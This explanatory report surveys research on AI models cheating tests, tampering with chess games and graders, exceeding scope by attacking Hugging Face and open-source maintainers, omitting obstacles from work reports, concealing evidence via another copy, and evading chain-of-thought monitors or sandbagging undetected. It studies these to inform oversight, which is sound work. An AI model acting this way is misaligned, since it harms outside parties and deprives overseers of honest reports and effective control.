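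GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tests when the tasks came from large software projects, but only 2.9% when they were short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that gave the wrong answer only when they detected a test. More capable models generally cheated more, though two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. On a set of short problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The strict instructions cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. One of the loose versions told the models to "pass all tests", which was impossible without cheating, so cheating under that version is weak evidence of indifference. But both models also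 cheated more than 85% of the time under a version without that phrase.

Zhong and colleagues then let the models flag an error in a task for a human, which ended the run. On the large projects with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A system whose only goal was to pass the tests would never flag an error, because doing so meant failing them. GPT-5 seems to cheat partly because it has no acceptable way to give up. It may also have learned that flagging errors earns approval, but in that case too it was not pursuing the test result for its own sake.

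METR's reminders told o3 how not to solve the task, whereas the strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* told models what to do instead. This may be why only the strict instructions worked well. By contrast, adding a sentence to a paperclip maximiser's instructions would not change its goal.

In both studies, the models broke limits that someone had stated or that the scoring made obvious. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) comes closer to testing an unstated limit. The researchers told models to win against a powerful chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, often interfered with the game without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

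Someone who asks for a win at chess assumes the player will move the pieces legally. But chess players don't usually have access to the computer's files, so the models could have taken the task as a puzzle about the computer. The man who suggested using a bridge in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle made the opposite mistake by treating a puzzle as a practical problem.

### Keeping a quantity in balance

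Unlike these tasks, *BioBlue* (2025) gave language models the chance to pursue something without limit, as the paperclip maximiser does. It used simple simulations in which more is not always better. In some, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. In others, it had to balance several quantities at once, or harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it.

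The models understood these objectives and often behaved sensibly for many steps, but then they tended to drift. Some ignored the target and kept increasing the quantity, and some maximised one quantity while neglecting the others. Similarly, an assistant asked to keep about 50 messages in an inbox might do so for weeks and then begin deleting everything.

*BioBlue* argues that the models' failures systematically resembled those of a runaway optimiser, so the models were not simply becoming incoherent. That makes the result relevant to the old warning about AI pursuing a narrow goal. However, the models stopped at the target at first, which a system that wanted as much as possible of one thing would have no reason to do unless it was hiding its aim. The models also tended to imitate their own earlier actions, so a run of increases could have led to more increases. This looks more like losing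 track of a limit than ignoring it from the start.

### A time horizon that depends on the marking

By 2026, models were cheating often enough to interfere with measurements of what they can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

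In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
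|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the estimates robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

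The first row measures how well Sol does a job within the rules, and the last measures how well it scores when any method counts. Müller and Cannon objected that the case for AI risk switches between two meanings of intelligence. METR's figures show that the distinction can matter in practice, although both rows measure skill at tasks someone else chose.

METR adds that a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate isn't a fixed property of Sol.

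### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and described the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

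Each agent had to break into a practice target by exploiting one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as failure. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which left many agents with an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

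Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any of their tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and check how they had obtained it, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the record. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. This fits the first agent in Kokotajlo's comparison, which pursues a high score by any means, including tampering with the grader.

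The investigators say that the agents realised, without being told, that attacking an outside company was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway. They therefore had this context in mind, and the best description is that they gave it too little weight to stop them.

Some agents, however, looked beyond their own scores and volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The investigators found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and one researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases.

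The 700 agents did not make independent decisions. About 95% were copies of a single research model, which the investigators call highly persistent and which OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of Sol. The agents also read each other's messages. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, and most never used the board.

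Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of Sol to analyse it. These copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that their account may therefore be too charitable to the agents. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

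### Better in one test and worse in another

The evidence on OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI tested it in realistic browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions, take more access than it needed, or get around controls. People often leave these limits unsaid, so the result is encouraging for everyday tasks such as clearing an inbox. It also suggests that later models could improve on the poor scores in *AM-Bench* and *Implicit Intelligence*. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

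The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which it asked models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything the tested model did, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt.

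Astra went beyond the task by attacking outside software projects and deceiving their maintainers. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI tested a wider range of ordinary work, while AISI looked for a kind of behaviour that had already appeared in recent incidents. The AISI figures count only completed attacks, so they may reflect Astra's greater skill as well as its willingness to try. Many of the attempts might have failed with the filters on. A rate of 0% means little without the number of trials, because a short run of tests can easily miss a rare failure.

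Astra often asked for permission before attacking, as a considerate agent should, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. This suggests that Astra knew the attack needed somebody's consent. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such a vague answer should not have been enough. A real supervisor could have refused the request, so AISI's set-up may understate how much asking would help. Loosemore wanted machines to consult people before acting, and this case shows why they must also recognise whether they have been given permission.

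In late September 2026, OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). This supports Pinker's view that companies have reasons not to release a product that ignores its limits. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because OpenAI didn't say in the statement what the model did or how often.

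OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's assessment that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. An assistant that does this might say it had cleared an inbox without mentioning that half the backups had failed.

### Permission, realism and training

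Some of this behaviour may have occurred because the models did not know what they were allowed to do, rather than because they disregarded what people wanted. In an exercise that led to real incidents in July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, but did not explicitly tell them which uses were allowed. According to OpenAI, AISI identified this as a possible cause of the models' unsanctioned actions. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

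Unclear permission is a good explanation for some of the July incidents, but models have also broken explicit rules. In its September tests, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The rules were also explicit in *ImpossibleBench* and in the tasks that led to the Hugging Face attack.

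A model may also doubt that its surroundings are real. If it believes nobody can be harmed, its mistake is closer to lacking context than to ignoring it. METR raised this possibility for o3, since a model might see a test as a game in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. An agent in that position could have mistaken a real system for part of the exercise.

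AISI regards the models' awareness that they were in a simulation as the main limitation of its September results. Such awareness is a less likely explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents described what they were doing as unethical, which would be odd if they thought nothing was at stake. A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave better than it otherwise would, because it thinks someone is watching. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, so its good results warrant the same caution as AISI's bad ones.

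The cheating most likely comes from training. METR points out that o3 cheated in its tests even though the model received no reward for its scores there. This suggests that cheating had earned rewards during training and that the habit carried over. In other experiments, reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited flaws in their instructions.

Training can reinforce a behaviour without giving a model a corresponding goal. MIRI describes a case in which one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and developers then trained new models on those answers, until several models mentioned the creatures excessively. This does not imply that the models have a goal involving goblins. Similarly, a model could habitually look for flaws in a scoring program without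 having a deeper goal.

The Hugging Face agents seem to have been doing more than reacting by reflex, since they pursued the same aim for days and changed their methods when one failed. But that aim still concerned the scoring of the benchmark they were working on. None of these studies followed a model across unrelated tasks to see whether it would keep pursuing one aim, or whether it would protect that aim from change, as Bostrom's argument about goal integrity predicts. The studies show capable models pursuing a task's measure of success even when this conflicted with purposes the models could describe, but they are not evidence that any model has a final goal, such as making paperclips, that it carries from one task to the next.

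To find out what training contributed, outside researchers would need much more access than they normally get. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### How far to trust a model's stated reasons

Conclusions about what these agents were trying to do rest largely on their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. That text is usually better evidence than the answers a model gives when someone questions it later, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw and METR did with o3.

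Several findings give good reason to take a model's chain of thought seriously. METR designed a classifier to detect reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. In the cases METR reviewed, o3's private reasoning closely matched the strategy it described openly. In other experiments, METR (2025) gave models clues they could use only by reasoning in writing, and that reasoning almost always revealed their use of the clues. The Hugging Face agents aimed to tamper with the record of their actions but showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, which makes it more credible evidence of their motives.

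A model can nevertheless hide its reasoning in some conditions. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). This does not show that Astra does so without being asked, and OpenAI says it has found no evidence of secret messages in the model's reasoning. But investigators can no longer assume that a model's intentions are harmless because its chain of thought looks harmless, and OpenAI says auditors need methods that do not depend on reading the chain of thought.

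Monitors also miss cheating that models made no special effort to hide. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models checking other models' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on large software projects.

METR found Sol's misconduct partly reassuring because it was easy to see. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also detect a more dangerous tendency, such as systematically seeking power. This is reasonable as long as the more dangerous tendency would be equally visible. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It noted that in one of the incidents OpenAI reported, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

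Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating can make this problem worse. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training runs and the monitor catches 60 of them. The model may learn to avoid the kinds of cheating that the monitor catches and continue with the kinds it misses. The monitor would then detect no cheating. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and fixing them, so that the model has less to gain from cheating and no particular reason to learn to hide it.
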